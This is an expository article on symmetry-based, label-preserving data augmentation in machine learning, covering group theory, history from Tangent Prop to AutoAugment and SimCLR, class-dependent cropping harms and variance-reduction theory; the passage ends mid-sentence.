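# Symmetry-based augmentation in machine learning: training on transformations that preserve the label

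## What a label-preserving transformation is

Symmetry-based augmentation is a machine learning technique that creates extra training examples from existing ones. A practitioner takes an input with a known correct answer, changes the input without changing the answer, and trains the system on the changed copy as well. This kind of change is called a label-preserving transformation. For example, a mirrored photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. The technique is routine in computer vision, and researchers also use it for board games, molecules, computer programs and formal logic. Preserving the label is a central requirement of almost all augmentation practice, according to *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020).

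Augmentation is usually used in supervised learning, where a training set pairs inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with their correct answers, or labels, $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The input might be a photograph and the label the name of the object in it. Training adjusts a model's parameters to bring its outputs close to the labels, as measured by a loss function. The aim is generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs outside the training set. A flexible model with few examples can fit all of them and still generalise badly, so extra examples help most when data are scarce. When data are plentiful, some developers skip augmentation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) left out rotated and reflected copies of its Go positions because the program's games against itself already supplied enough data.

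### The eight symmetries of a square

Eight transformations map a square grid onto itself. They are the identity, which leaves the grid unchanged, rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and reflections left to right, top to bottom, and across either diagonal. Applying any two in succession gives one of the eight, and each can be undone by one of the eight. A set of transformations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set is a group, and this one is called $D_4$. If $g$ is a transformation in the group, $gx$ is the result of applying it to the input $x$, and the orbit of $x$ is the set of all such results. The orbit of a picture usually contains eight versions, but it contains four if the picture's only symmetry is left-right reflection, and one if the picture is a blank square.

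Now let $f$ be the function that gives the correct answer for each input. If the input is a picture of a daisy and the task is to name the flower, turning the picture changes nothing about the answer:

$$f(gx) = f(x).$$

This is invariance. A Sudoku board behaves differently, because the answer is itself a board. A quarter turn clockwise moves the cell in row $r$ and column $c$ to row $c$ and column $10 - r$, so a clue in row 1, column 2 lands in row 2, column 9. Every digit of the solution has to make the same move. The property is equivariance:

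$$f(gx) = g f(x).$$

Sudoku is equivariant under rotation and reflection, meaning that the valid solutions of a transformed puzzle are exactly the transformed solutions of the original. This is because rotations and reflections map rows and columns to rows and columns, and boxes to boxes. *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves this property and uses it to test language models. If someone transforms the puzzle but not the solution, the training example is false because the solution contradicts the clues. Calling these transformations "label-preserving" stretches the term slightly, since the solution stays the same only in the sense that it is rotated or reflected along with the puzzle.

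A transformation can preserve one label of an input and change another. For example, a Go program may learn to predict both the winner and the next move from a position. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) applies one of the eight board symmetries at random to each Go position and keeps the outcome estimate unchanged, but a recommended move would have to be transformed with the board. Sometimes the label only changes sign. In *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020), mirroring a picture of the road means negating the steering angle, because a left bend becomes a right bend. *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) predicts four numbers that describe how easily fluid flows through a material. A left-right flip reverses the sign of two of them, a quarter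 turn also swaps numbers around, and a half turn leaves all four unchanged.

Invariance and equivariance can also describe a model, but neither guarantees that the model is accurate. A model that calls every picture a daisy is perfectly invariant but nearly useless. Hong and colleagues point out that an equivariant model can likewise be consistently wrong.

### The augmented training objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss $\ell$ over the $n$ examples. Augmented training minimises an average over examples and over transformations:

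$$\bar{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \ell\big(h_\theta(gx_i),\, gy_i\big).$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $|G|$ is the number of transformations, which is eight for the square. In an invariant task, $gy_i$ is $y_i$. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that drawing one random transformation for each example at each training step can replace computing the full inner average, because the resulting update points, on average, in the direction that the full average would give. Under suitable conditions, the inner average also reduces variance, and therefore error.

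When the group is large, transformations have to be drawn at random. Sudoku has many more symmetries than the eight, because one can also relabel the digits, permute the three horizontal bands and the rows inside each band, and do the same with the columns. Together these give about 1.2 trillion transformations. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, call training on every transformed copy full augmentation and training on a subset partial augmentation. They prove, for a classical family of estimators, that exact invariance requires the whole group whenever the estimator is expressive enough.

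So augmentation encourages a symmetry in the trained model but doesn't guarantee it. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examines the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small puzzle-solving network whose training included transformed Sudoku boards. Letting the model attempt as few as nine relabelled versions of each puzzle improved its exact accuracy by 18.2%. A fully equivariant model would have gained nothing, because its answers to all the versions would have been equivalent.

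### Correct labels and likely inputs

*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) notes that augmentation changes the data distribution rather than the model. Adding rotated copies to a set of upright rectangles, for example, produces a set with rectangles at every angle. Even if the tilted rectangles are labeled correctly, the model may never encounter one after training.

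Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, distinguish an explicit assumption from an implicit one. The explicit assumption is $f(gx) = gf(x)$, meaning that the transformed copies have the right answers. The implicit assumption is $p(x) \approx p(gx)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that $x$ occurs, meaning that the copies are about as likely to occur as the originals. Baseballs meet both assumptions because photographs show them in any orientation, but coffee mugs meet only the first because they mostly appear with the handle at the side.

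Turning a street photograph upside down preserves the label, because a bus in it is still a bus. But people rarely take street photographs upside down, and a model trained on such copies can no longer rely on the sky being at the top, which was a useful clue. Whether losing that clue is worthwhile depends on how the model will be used. *Objaverse* (2022) points out that standard image collections mostly show objects from the front in their usual orientation, while a self-driving car will frequently encounter other orientations and has to handle them safely.

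The second condition fails more often than one might guess, even for left-right mirroring. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell mirrored Instagram photographs from unmirrored ones. It was 92% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that accuracy came from traces of image compression near the edges, and random cropping reduced it to 80%. The remaining clues included writing, which side a shirt buttons on, and how people hold guitars.

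Lawrence and colleagues turn the same idea into a general test. They leave half of a dataset unchanged, apply random transformations to the other half, and train a classifier to tell which half an item came from. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the four quarter turns as the group, the best possible score is 87.5%, because a quarter of the "transformed" items are turned by zero degrees and can't be distinguished from originals. The classifier scored 86.9%, so the digits are about as far from rotational symmetry as they could be. But a high score does not establish whether augmentation will do harm. On QM9, a collection of small molecules, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, yet training on rotated copies helped, or did no significant harm, for nearly every property, even on unrotated test molecules.

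Some theoretical work combines the two conditions. Chen and colleagues assume that an image together with its label has roughly the same distribution after the transformation, which requires both correct labels and likely inputs. The distinction still matters in practice, because augmentation can make transformed inputs common within the training set but can't correct their labels. Drawing transformations uniformly from the whole group makes every version of an input equally common there, even if some versions are rare in reality, but any wrong labels stay wrong.

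### Exact, approximate and one-way changes

In the Sudoku example, the rules guarantee that the label stays exactly the same. Many other useful transformations preserve the label only within limits. For example, *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) rotates handwritten digits by at most 30 degrees and shifts them by at most two pixels, because a larger shift could cut off part of a digit and in effect turn it into another.

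Kim, Lechaume-Robert and von Lilienfeld (2026), in *Approximate label symmetries improve data efficiency*, study the effect of training on slightly wrong labels. They predict the energy $E(q)$ of a water molecule when a vibration displaces its atoms by an amount $q$ from their resting positions. Near rest, the energy is almost the same for $q$ and $-q$, so each known energy can also serve as the label for the mirrored displacement. In a power series for $E$, the even terms are the same for both displacements but the cubic term changes sign, so the mirrored label is off by about $\tfrac{1}{3}q^3E'''(0)$. With unlimited data, the model would be trained on a true and a slightly wrong label at every point and would predict their average, $\tfrac{1}{2}(E(q)+E(-q))$, so half the label error remains however much data is added. For target errors above that limit, the model trained with mirrored points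 needed fewer calculated energies. Approximate copies are therefore worth adding to a small dataset but not to a very large one, unless the labels can be corrected. Here, the known stiffness of the vibration can be used to remove the cubic error from the mirrored label.

Cropping a photograph preserves its label as long as the object stays in the frame, but crops do not form a group because no further operation can restore the part that was cut off, as *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) notes. Shrinking an image is also one-way, so *Scale Equivariant U-Net* (2022) handles it with a semigroup, a structure whose members can be combined but need not be reversible. One-way changes can still make good training data, but they do not produce an orbit of interchangeable versions, because the original may contain information that the copy lacks. Some rewrites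 of code and mathematics also fail to form a closed group, and for these Hong and colleagues instead use validated pairs of an original and its rewrite.

Adding random noise to inputs is also called augmentation, but Chen and colleagues consider it "fundamentally different". Noise has a smoothing effect and cannot make a distribution exactly invariant. For example, rotating a Sudoku board by a quarter turn moves every cell except the central one, and the solution, rotated the same way, is still correct. Changing a single clue at random alters the board much less, but makes the old solution wrong.

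Transforming a puzzle differs from generating a new one, which needs a solver to supply its answer. A transformed puzzle's answer comes from applying the same transformation to the original solution, but the puzzle requires no new reasoning. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) trains a Sudoku model on ten base puzzles and, in every pass through them, replaces each with a randomly transformed version and its matching solution. The model can train on a different board at every step, but every board is a variant of one of the ten. If none of the ten requires a certain chain of deductions, none of their trillions of variants does either.

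### The upside-down 6

A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, which is the standard objection to careless rotation. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) sort digits by what a half turn does to them. A 0 stays a 0, so a model that ignores half turns is correct there. The same model is incorrect for a 6, which becomes a different digit that also occurs in the data. An upside-down 4 does not occur in the data, so the symmetry is "extrinsic" and may help or hurt. They also derive the lowest possible error for such a model. It must give the same answer for an image and its upside-down copy (together called an orbit), so it makes the fewest errors by choosing the more common label. If every 6 were exactly some 9 upside down, and each digit made up a tenth of the data, the model would get at least a tenth of all digits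 wrong.

Rotation causes less trouble with real handwriting. When Lawrence and colleagues trained on rotated MNIST digits, accuracy on upright digits fell only from 98.8% to 97.6%. They therefore treat 6 and 9 as distinct digits that look alike, so a rotated 6 is still a 6 and the problem is with the second condition. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) takes the other view for photographs of house numbers. It removes rotation as a "wrong invariance", and does the same with horizontal shifts because an 8 pushed halfway out of the picture looks like a 3.

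Whether a transformation preserves the label depends on the task. If the task is to read a numeral as it lies on the page, a half turn changes the label from 6 to 9. If the task is to recover what the writer wrote, on sheets that may have been scanned upside down, a half turn preserves the label, and the model must use small differences in penmanship to tell 6 from 9. Similarly, a half turn doesn't change the name of the object in a photograph, but it does change the label in *Why my photos look sideways or upside down?* (2017), where the task is to detect which way up the photograph is.

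In board games, too, whether the board's eight rotations and reflections preserve the label depends on the game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain that the rules of Go do not change under rotation or reflection, and that the Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight versions of each position. Its successor AlphaZero, which also had to learn chess and shogi, used none of these symmetries. Chess pawns only move forward, so the best move in a position is no guide to the best move after a quarter turn. Even a left-right reflection is generally valid only once both players have lost the right to castle, because castling differs on the two sides of the board.

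## Image augmentation from distorted digits to learned policies

Handwriting recognition was one of the first applications of label-preserving transformations. A 3 that is slightly tilted, shifted or stretched is still a 3, and by 1990 researchers were adding distorted copies of characters to their training sets. Around the same time, Yaser Abu-Mostafa, a computer scientist at Caltech, developed a more general approach based on "hints", his term for anything a practitioner knows about the correct function besides the training examples. Invariance is one such hint. A learner can be trained on it with virtual examples, such as an image $x$ and a shifted copy $x'$, using the penalty $(h_\theta(x)-h_\theta(x'))^2$. The pair needs no label because the penalty depends only on the difference between the two outputs. Tomaso Poggio and Thomas Vetter applied a similar idea to object recognition in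 1992, using the fact that one picture of an object with mirror symmetry, which a face roughly has, yields a second, virtual view.

### Tangent Prop

In *Tangent Prop* (1992), Simard, Victorri and colleagues pointed out two disadvantages of training on distorted copies. Someone has to choose how large the distortions should be and how many copies to make. The copies also resemble the originals so closely that each one adds little information, which makes training slow. Their alternative penalises the network if its output changes when the image rotates or shifts very slightly, and it requires no additional images.

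Let $s(\alpha, x)$ be the image $x$ rotated by the angle $\alpha$, so that $s(0,x)=x$. If the brightness of each pixel is one coordinate, an image is a point in a space with as many dimensions as it has pixels, and a gradual rotation moves that point along a curve. The direction of the curve at $x$ is the tangent vector. To compute it for a 16 × 16 picture of a digit, one rotates the picture by a tiny angle, with some smoothing, takes the difference from the original pixel by pixel, and divides by the angle. Training then minimises

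$$E+\mu\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\left\|K_i(x)-\left.\frac{\partial G(s_i(\alpha,x))}{\partial\alpha}\right|_{\alpha=0}\right\|^2 .$$

Here $E$ is the ordinary loss, $G$ is the function the network computes, and $i$ indexes the chosen transformations. $K_i(x)$ is the rate at which the output should change, which is zero for an invariant task, and $\mu$ weights the penalty. By the chain rule, the derivative in the formula is the network's sensitivity to each pixel multiplied by the tangent vector, so an extended form of the usual training algorithm can compute it.

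Combining small transformations adds their tangent vectors, so if small horizontal and vertical shifts leave a network's output unchanged, small diagonal shifts do too. Six tangent vectors are enough to cover every linear change of an image's coordinates.

Simard and colleagues tested the method on 480 handwritten digits, training on between 10 and 320 of them, and reported that it reduces the amount of training data needed. They compared it directly with training on distorted copies only on a toy problem, a function of one variable with three flat stretches. One network trained on nine points spread over the flat stretches, and the other on three points with a penalty on the slope at each. The first took about 8,000 passes through its data to settle, and the second about 1,300. Each of the second network's passes also took less computation, so the overall speedup was roughly tenfold. However,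 the penalty acts only on the slope at the original image, so it does not directly constrain the output for a digit tilted by 20 degrees.

### Affine and elastic distortions

Most later systems used distorted copies anyway. LeNet-5, published in 1998, was a convolutional network, which applied the same small filters at every position in the image. Its developers trained it on the 60,000 digits of MNIST and then on those digits plus 540,000 distorted versions. They shifted, scaled, squeezed and horizontally sheared the digits, using only affine distortions, which keep straight lines straight. They kept total training the same, so each image appeared about twice instead of 20 times. The error rate on 10,000 test digits fell from 0.95% to 0.8%, or about 15 fewer mistakes. This drop was not much more than the stated uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points.

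Distorted digits also helped in combining networks. One method trains a second network on a mixture in which half the examples are ones the first network got wrong. An earlier relative of LeNet-5 made too few mistakes on the original training set to supply that half, so distorted digits provided the rest. The combined networks had an error rate of 0.7%, the best result in that comparison.

In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt listed tangent prop, on which Simard had been lead author, among the complications a good digit recogniser could do without. They recommended training on copies of the digits distorted in a new way instead. The distortions should be irregular but smooth, because people's hands wobble as they write and inertia smooths out the wobble.

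To make an elastic distortion, a program draws a random horizontal and a random vertical displacement for every pixel, each between −1 and 1. It blurs these displacements with a Gaussian filter of width $\sigma$ so that neighbouring pixels move in similar directions. It then rescales them to a standard size and multiplies them by a strength $\alpha$. A very small $\sigma$ scatters the pixels and breaks up the digit, while a very large one just shifts the whole image. In between, the digit bends as if drawn on rubber. The best settings for 29 × 29 images were $\sigma=4$ and $\alpha=34$.

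| Network | No distortion | Affine | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 300 hidden units (1998) | 4.7% | 3.6% | – |
| LeNet-5 (1998) | 0.95% | 0.8% | – |
| Fully connected, 800 hidden units (2003) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Convolutional (2003) | – | 0.6% | 0.4% |

*Error rates on the MNIST test digits. The 2003 networks also used a different loss function and faster computers, so comparisons are safest within a row.*

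The 0.4% was the lowest error rate known on MNIST at the time. Within each row, the richer set of distortions gave the lower error. When both networks trained on elastic distortions, the convolutional one still had a lower error than the fully connected one, so the extra examples did not fully make up for the lack of a convolutional design. The approach adds work only during training, so recognising a digit takes no longer than before.

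### Crops, flips and colour shifts

AlexNet brought augmentation to large collections of photographs. This convolutional network won the annual ImageNet competition in 2012, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It had 60 million parameters but only 1.2 million training photographs, which was few for a network of that size. Its developers scaled each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and trained the network on random 224 × 224 patches and their mirror images. With about 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions for the patch, and two orientations, this multiplied the training set by $32 \times 32 \times 2 = 2048$, although the copies were very similar to one another. Without the patches, the network overfitted so badly that its developers would have had to make it much smaller.

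A second transformation altered the colours. The developers computed the main directions in which the red, green and blue values varied across the training photographs, and shifted all the pixels of an image by a random amount along each. This imitates a change in the brightness or tint of the light, which does not affect what the object is. The colour shifts lowered the error rate by more than one percentage point. At test time, the developers averaged the network's predictions for five patches of each photograph and their mirror images.

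The winning entry, which combined seven networks, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct category is not among the five best guesses. Augmentation was only one of several reasons for the difference, along with the size of the network and the graphics processors that made it possible to train.

### Automatic search

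Researchers still chose transformations by judgment, and a choice that worked for one dataset could fail on another. Mirroring helps with photographs of animals and vehicles but not with handwritten digits. In *AutoAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) noted that the 2012 recipe was still the standard for ImageNet with small changes, and set out to replace manual selection with an automated search.

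AutoAugment searches over 16 image operations, including rotation, shearing, contrast changes, and colour inversion. Each operation has one of 10 strengths and one of 11 probabilities of being applied. Two operations in sequence form a sub-policy, and five sub-policies form a policy, which gives $(16\times10\times11)^{10}$, or about $2.9\times10^{22}$, possibilities. A controller network proposes a policy, and a small image classifier trains from scratch with it, applying one of the five sub-policies at random to each image. The classifier's accuracy on held-out images is the controller's reward. After about 15,000 proposals, the search merges the five best policies into one with 25 sub-policies.

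On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, the lowest error rate fell from 2.1% to 1.5%. On ImageNet, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, rose from 76.3% to 77.6%. The gains in percentage points were larger when data were scarce. One network's error fell from 2.9% to 2.0% when trained on all of CIFAR-10, and from 17.1% to 10.0% when trained on only 4,000 of its images.

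The selected operations also show how much the useful transformations depend on the task. For photographs of house numbers, the search often chose colour inversion, since a 5 with its colours inverted is still a 5. It also often chose shearing, because house numbers often appear at a slant. For CIFAR-10, it almost never chose inversion and mostly chose colour and contrast adjustments.

Another result with house numbers shows that a fixed augmentation recipe can help with one amount of training data and hurt with another. Cutout, a popular transformation, blanks out a random square of the image. It reduced one network's error from 1.5% to 1.3% with the full set of about 600,000 training images, but raised the same network's error from 13.2% to 32.5% with only 1,000. In both cases, the square measured 20 × 20 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, so it could easily hide most of the digit. The network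 could apparently tolerate many unreadable examples only when it also had plenty of readable ones.

On CIFAR-10, a standard network had an error of 3.9% with flips and crops, 3.1% with Cutout added, and 2.6% with the learned policy as well. When Cubuk and colleagues replaced the learned policy with completely random ones, the average error was 3.1%, no better than with Cutout alone. When they kept the learned operations but randomised their probabilities and strengths, the error was 3.0%. Most of the search's half-point advantage over random policies therefore came from the learned probabilities and strengths, and the choice of operations added only about 0.1 points.

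AutoAugment's search took about 5,000 hours of graphics processor time for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) attributes this to training thousands of models to completion, and instead learns a schedule in which the transformations change as training proceeds. RandAugment, which several of AutoAugment's developers published in 2019, nearly eliminated the search. It applies $N$ randomly chosen operations, all at the same strength $M$, and a practitioner only has to try a few values of these two numbers. On ImageNet it raised a large network's accuracy from 84.0% to 85.0%. Its developers also found that larger networks and larger datasets benefit from stronger transformations. This undermines the shortcut that made AutoAugment's search practical, which was to use a small network and a small part of the data.

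### Transformations in place of labels

In all of these methods the label comes first, and the transformation has to respect it. Contrastive learning does without labels. SimCLR, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, takes a batch of unlabelled photographs and makes two randomly transformed views of each. The network turns every view into a vector, and training pulls the two vectors from the same photograph together while pushing apart those from different photographs. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the vectors for two views of one photograph, the loss for that pair is

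$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. The loss is small when $z_i$ is much closer to its partner than to anything else.

In SimCLR, the transformations define the training task because they determine which images count as the same. Its views of a photograph differ in cropping, mirroring, colour and blur. Crops alone work poorly because two patches of one photograph usually have similar colours, so the network can match them by colour without representing any shapes. Random colour changes remove that shortcut, but they also discourage the network from representing colour at all, which is a disadvantage if it is later used to distinguish flowers that differ mainly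 in colour. A simple classifier trained on SimCLR's features reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a standard ResNet-50 trained with labels, though SimCLR needed a much larger network.

Recent work still uses crops. Meta's DINOv3 (2025) trains a network without labels on about 1.7 billion images. It takes two large and eight small crops of each image and trains the network to represent them consistently.

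### When a crop removes the object

AlexNet's patches always kept 77% of the picture. The usual method today, Random Resized Crop, selects a random region and enlarges it, and by default the region can be as little as 8% of the picture. This raises average accuracy on ImageNet, but Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun showed in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022) that it greatly reduces accuracy on some categories. They trained ResNet-50 with different lower limits on crop size and averaged 20 runs for each. As the limit fell from 100% to 8%, accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

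The damage carried over to another task. Balestriero and colleagues froze the trained network and fitted a new classifier to its outputs for iNaturalist, a dataset covering 10,000 categories of living things. Accuracy on one of those categories was 70% without random crops in the original training and 30% with them.

One explanation is that the same crop preserves the label for some categories but not others. When six trained networks were given cropped photographs, they could, on average, still recognise the object until less than about 30% of the picture remained. For some categories 8% was enough, while for others accuracy began to drop at around 50%. Cropping can therefore unbalance a training set that has equal numbers of photographs in each category, by leaving some categories with many more recognisable examples than others.

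But crops without the object can't fully explain the uneven effects, because weight decay, a standard technique that discourages large parameters and does not alter the images, had them too. For 30.3% of ResNet-50's categories, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that weight decay improved accuracy, compared with 4.5% for random crops. The effect of crops also depended on the network, with figures of only 1.0% and 0.1% for two newer designs.

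Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that much of the apparent harm came from ImageNet's labels. Each photograph has one official label, even if it shows several things or fits two categories that mean nearly the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". They rescored the networks with labels that human annotators had reassessed, allowing more than one correct answer. The 50 worst-affected categories lost about 5 percentage points on average under the official labels but only 1 under the new ones. The number of categories that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. Barn spiders, the most striking example in the earlier work, turned out to do best with the strongest cropping.

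The remaining losses mostly involved confusion between related categories. A random crop of a car may contain only a wheel. The training label is still "car", so the network learns to label pictures of wheels as "car", and accuracy on the "wheel" category drops. Similarly, a crop of a photograph labelled "academic gown" may show only the mortarboard, the flat cap worn with it. Among the confusions affecting the worst-hit categories, about 53% were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, 21% were between objects that often appear together, and 16% were between categories that are practically the same. The other 10% were between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow. These are the most worrying because ambiguous labels can't explain them.

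This account also suggests why it doesn't help to turn off random crops only for the categories they harm. When Balestriero and colleagues tried this, accuracy on those categories fell just as before. In the car example, this means leaving the wheel photographs whole while still labelling close-ups of wheels as "car". Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the cropping for the categories that the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car". For each of these, they chose the crop limit that minimised the total number of missed examples and false alarms.

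| Cropping in training | All 1,000 categories | 50 worst-affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for all (down to 8%) | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Mild for all (down to 60%) | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| None for categories that lose accuracy | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Weaker for 50 over-predicted categories | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

*ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, scored with the official labels.*

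Their remedy achieves nearly half of the gain that the worst-affected categories would get from mild cropping of every category, and lowers overall accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. It first requires training several networks at different augmentation strengths to find which categories are over-predicted. Their recommendation for practitioners who only want to know whether they have a problem is to train one additional network with milder augmentation and compare the two networks category by category.

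Other transformations cause similar confusions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that RandAugment and random colour changes often affect pairs of categories that differ in colour or texture, which those operations disturb. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding to methods that combine two training images into one. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) treats the problem as a two-player game and reports a smaller gap between the best and worst categories on five datasets.

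### Go as the exact case

None of this can happen in Go, because the board's eight symmetries never change the winner and nothing is cropped away. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) trained on all eight versions of each position. It also applied a random rotation or reflection each time its network evaluated a position while planning a move. If the network's evaluation was wrong in one orientation, evaluations in other orientations could partly cancel the error.

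AlphaZero, which also had to learn chess and shogi, did neither. It still won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The match does not isolate the effect of augmentation, since the two programs also differed in other ways, such as how they updated the network that played the training games. But it shows that using even a valid symmetry can be unnecessary. Self-play can generate new positions as needed, whereas AlexNet had a fixed number of photographs to train on.

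## Why averaging over transformed copies can reduce error

Training on transformed copies of examples can make a model more accurate, even though the copies contain no new observations, partly because averaging over them reduces noise. Suppose a carpenter measures each of a table's two front legs $n$ times, with independent errors that have a variance of 1 square millimetre. The table is symmetrical, so the legs have the same length. A mirror image of the table would swap the left and right readings, so the carpenter can add a swapped copy of every pair to the list. Averaging over the longer list gives both legs the same estimate, based on $2n$ readings instead of $n$. The variance of each estimate falls from $1/n$ to $1/(2n)$, and the expected total squared error for the two legs falls from $2/n$ to $1/n$.

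Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any finite group of transformations, many infinite ones, and almost any quantity calculated from data.

### The orbit-averaging theorem

Let $X$ be a random example, including its label, and let $f(X)$ be a number calculated from it, such as a model's loss. The orbit average of $f$ is its average over all the transformed versions of the example:

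$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(gx).$$

The theorem assumes exact invariance, meaning that $gX$ has the same probability distribution as $X$ for every $g$. For mirrored photographs, every photograph must be exactly as common as its mirror image and have the same label.

Because $gX$ and $X$ have the same distribution, $f(gX)$ and $f(X)$ have the same mean and the same variance. This is true of every transformation, so it is also true of one picked at random. It follows that $\bar f(X)$ has the same mean as $f(X)$. The variance of $f(gX)$ comes partly from the choice of example and partly from the choice of transformation, and the law of total variance separates the two:

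$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(X)=\mathrm{Var}\,\bar f(X)+\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}_g\,f(gX)\big].$$

The last term is the variance within an orbit, averaged over examples. It can't be negative, so the variance of $\bar f$ is never greater than that of $f$. The two are equal only if $f$ is constant on each orbit.

For example, suppose two photographs and their mirror images are all equally likely. Let $f$ be 2 and 6 for the first photograph and its mirror image, and 8 and 12 for the second. The mean is 7 and the variance is 13. The orbit averages are 4 and 10, which have the same mean but a variance of 9. Averaging removes the variance within each pair, which is 4.

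If $f$ is an estimate calculated from a whole dataset, averaging it over the group leaves its bias unchanged and cannot raise its variance, so its expected squared error cannot rise either. In model training, the relevant quantity is the gradient $\nabla L(\theta,X)$, which determines how an example changes the parameters $\theta$. Chen and colleagues show that, with many examples, the covariance of the parameter errors (multiplied by $n$) falls from $\Sigma_0$ to

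$$\Sigma_0-V^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Cov}_g\nabla L(\theta_0,gX)\big]\,V^{-1},$$

where $\theta_0$ is the best setting of the parameters and $V$ is the curvature of the average loss there. The improvement is large if different versions of an example push the parameters in different directions, and zero if they all push in the same direction. This formula assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the dataset grows, so it does not describe a network with more parameters than examples.

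Averaging over several random transformations as training proceeds reduces variance. Picking one at random does not reduce the variance of a single training step, since $f(gX)$ varies as much as $f(X)$. The same decomposition holds for an average over any $k$ transformations, reversible or not, that leave the distribution unchanged, so they need not make up the whole group.

Averaging can also take place after training. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, split a model's prediction function $f$ into its orbit average $\bar f$ and a remainder $f-\bar f$. If the input distribution and the correct function are both invariant, replacing $f$ with $\bar f$ lowers the expected squared error by exactly the mean square of the remainder, however the model was trained. This result supports averaging predictions over an image and its mirror image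 at test time, as AlexNet did.

### When the symmetry is only approximate

If the transformed data have a different distribution from the originals, $f(gX)$ and $f(X)$ can have different means, in which case averaging introduces a bias. Chen and colleagues show that this bias is no larger than the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of $f(gX)$ and $f(X)$, averaged over the group. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The variances can also differ, so averaging is no longer certain to reduce the variance.

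The carpenter's table shows how the bias and the variance trade off. Suppose the legs actually differ in length by $d$ millimetres. Averaging over the swap gives both the same estimate, which is on average $d/2$ too long for one leg and $d/2$ too short for the other. This adds $2(d/2)^2=d^2/2$ to the total squared error:

$$\text{separate averages: }\frac{2}{n}\qquad\qquad\text{with swapped copies: }\frac{1}{n}+\frac{d^2}{2}.$$

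The swapped copies reduce the error only if $d^2<2/n$. If the legs differ by 0.2 mm, the break-even point is 50 measurements.

| Measurements of each leg | Separate averages | With swapped copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.021 |

*Expected total squared error, in square millimetres, for legs that differ by 0.2 mm.*

With ten measurements, the slightly false symmetry removes 40% of the error. With a thousand, it makes the error about ten times as large, because more data reduce the variance but not the bias. Likewise, in the general theorem, when the symmetry is false, the squared bias stays fixed while the other terms shrink in proportion to $1/n$. The mirrored vibrations of the water molecule were a similar case.

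The carpenter could also give the swapped pairs less weight than the originals. If they receive a quarter of the total weight instead of half, the error at 50 measurements is 0.030, lower than with either of the other methods. The best share is $1/(2+nd^2)$, which is one half for an exact symmetry and otherwise approaches zero as data accumulate. Since $d$ is usually unknown, a practitioner would have to choose the share by testing on held-out data.

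This rule does not apply to every method called augmentation. Cutout, which blanks out part of an image, hurt performance on house numbers when there was little data and helped when there was a lot. Chen and colleagues group this kind of masking with added noise, which their theory does not cover. Masking removes information from the original, unlike swapping a pair of measurements.

### How large the gain can be

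The swap belongs to a group of two transformations, and it halves the carpenter's error. This might suggest that a group of $|G|$ transformations is always worth $|G|$ times as much data. But if the values of $f$ on different versions of an example have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, then

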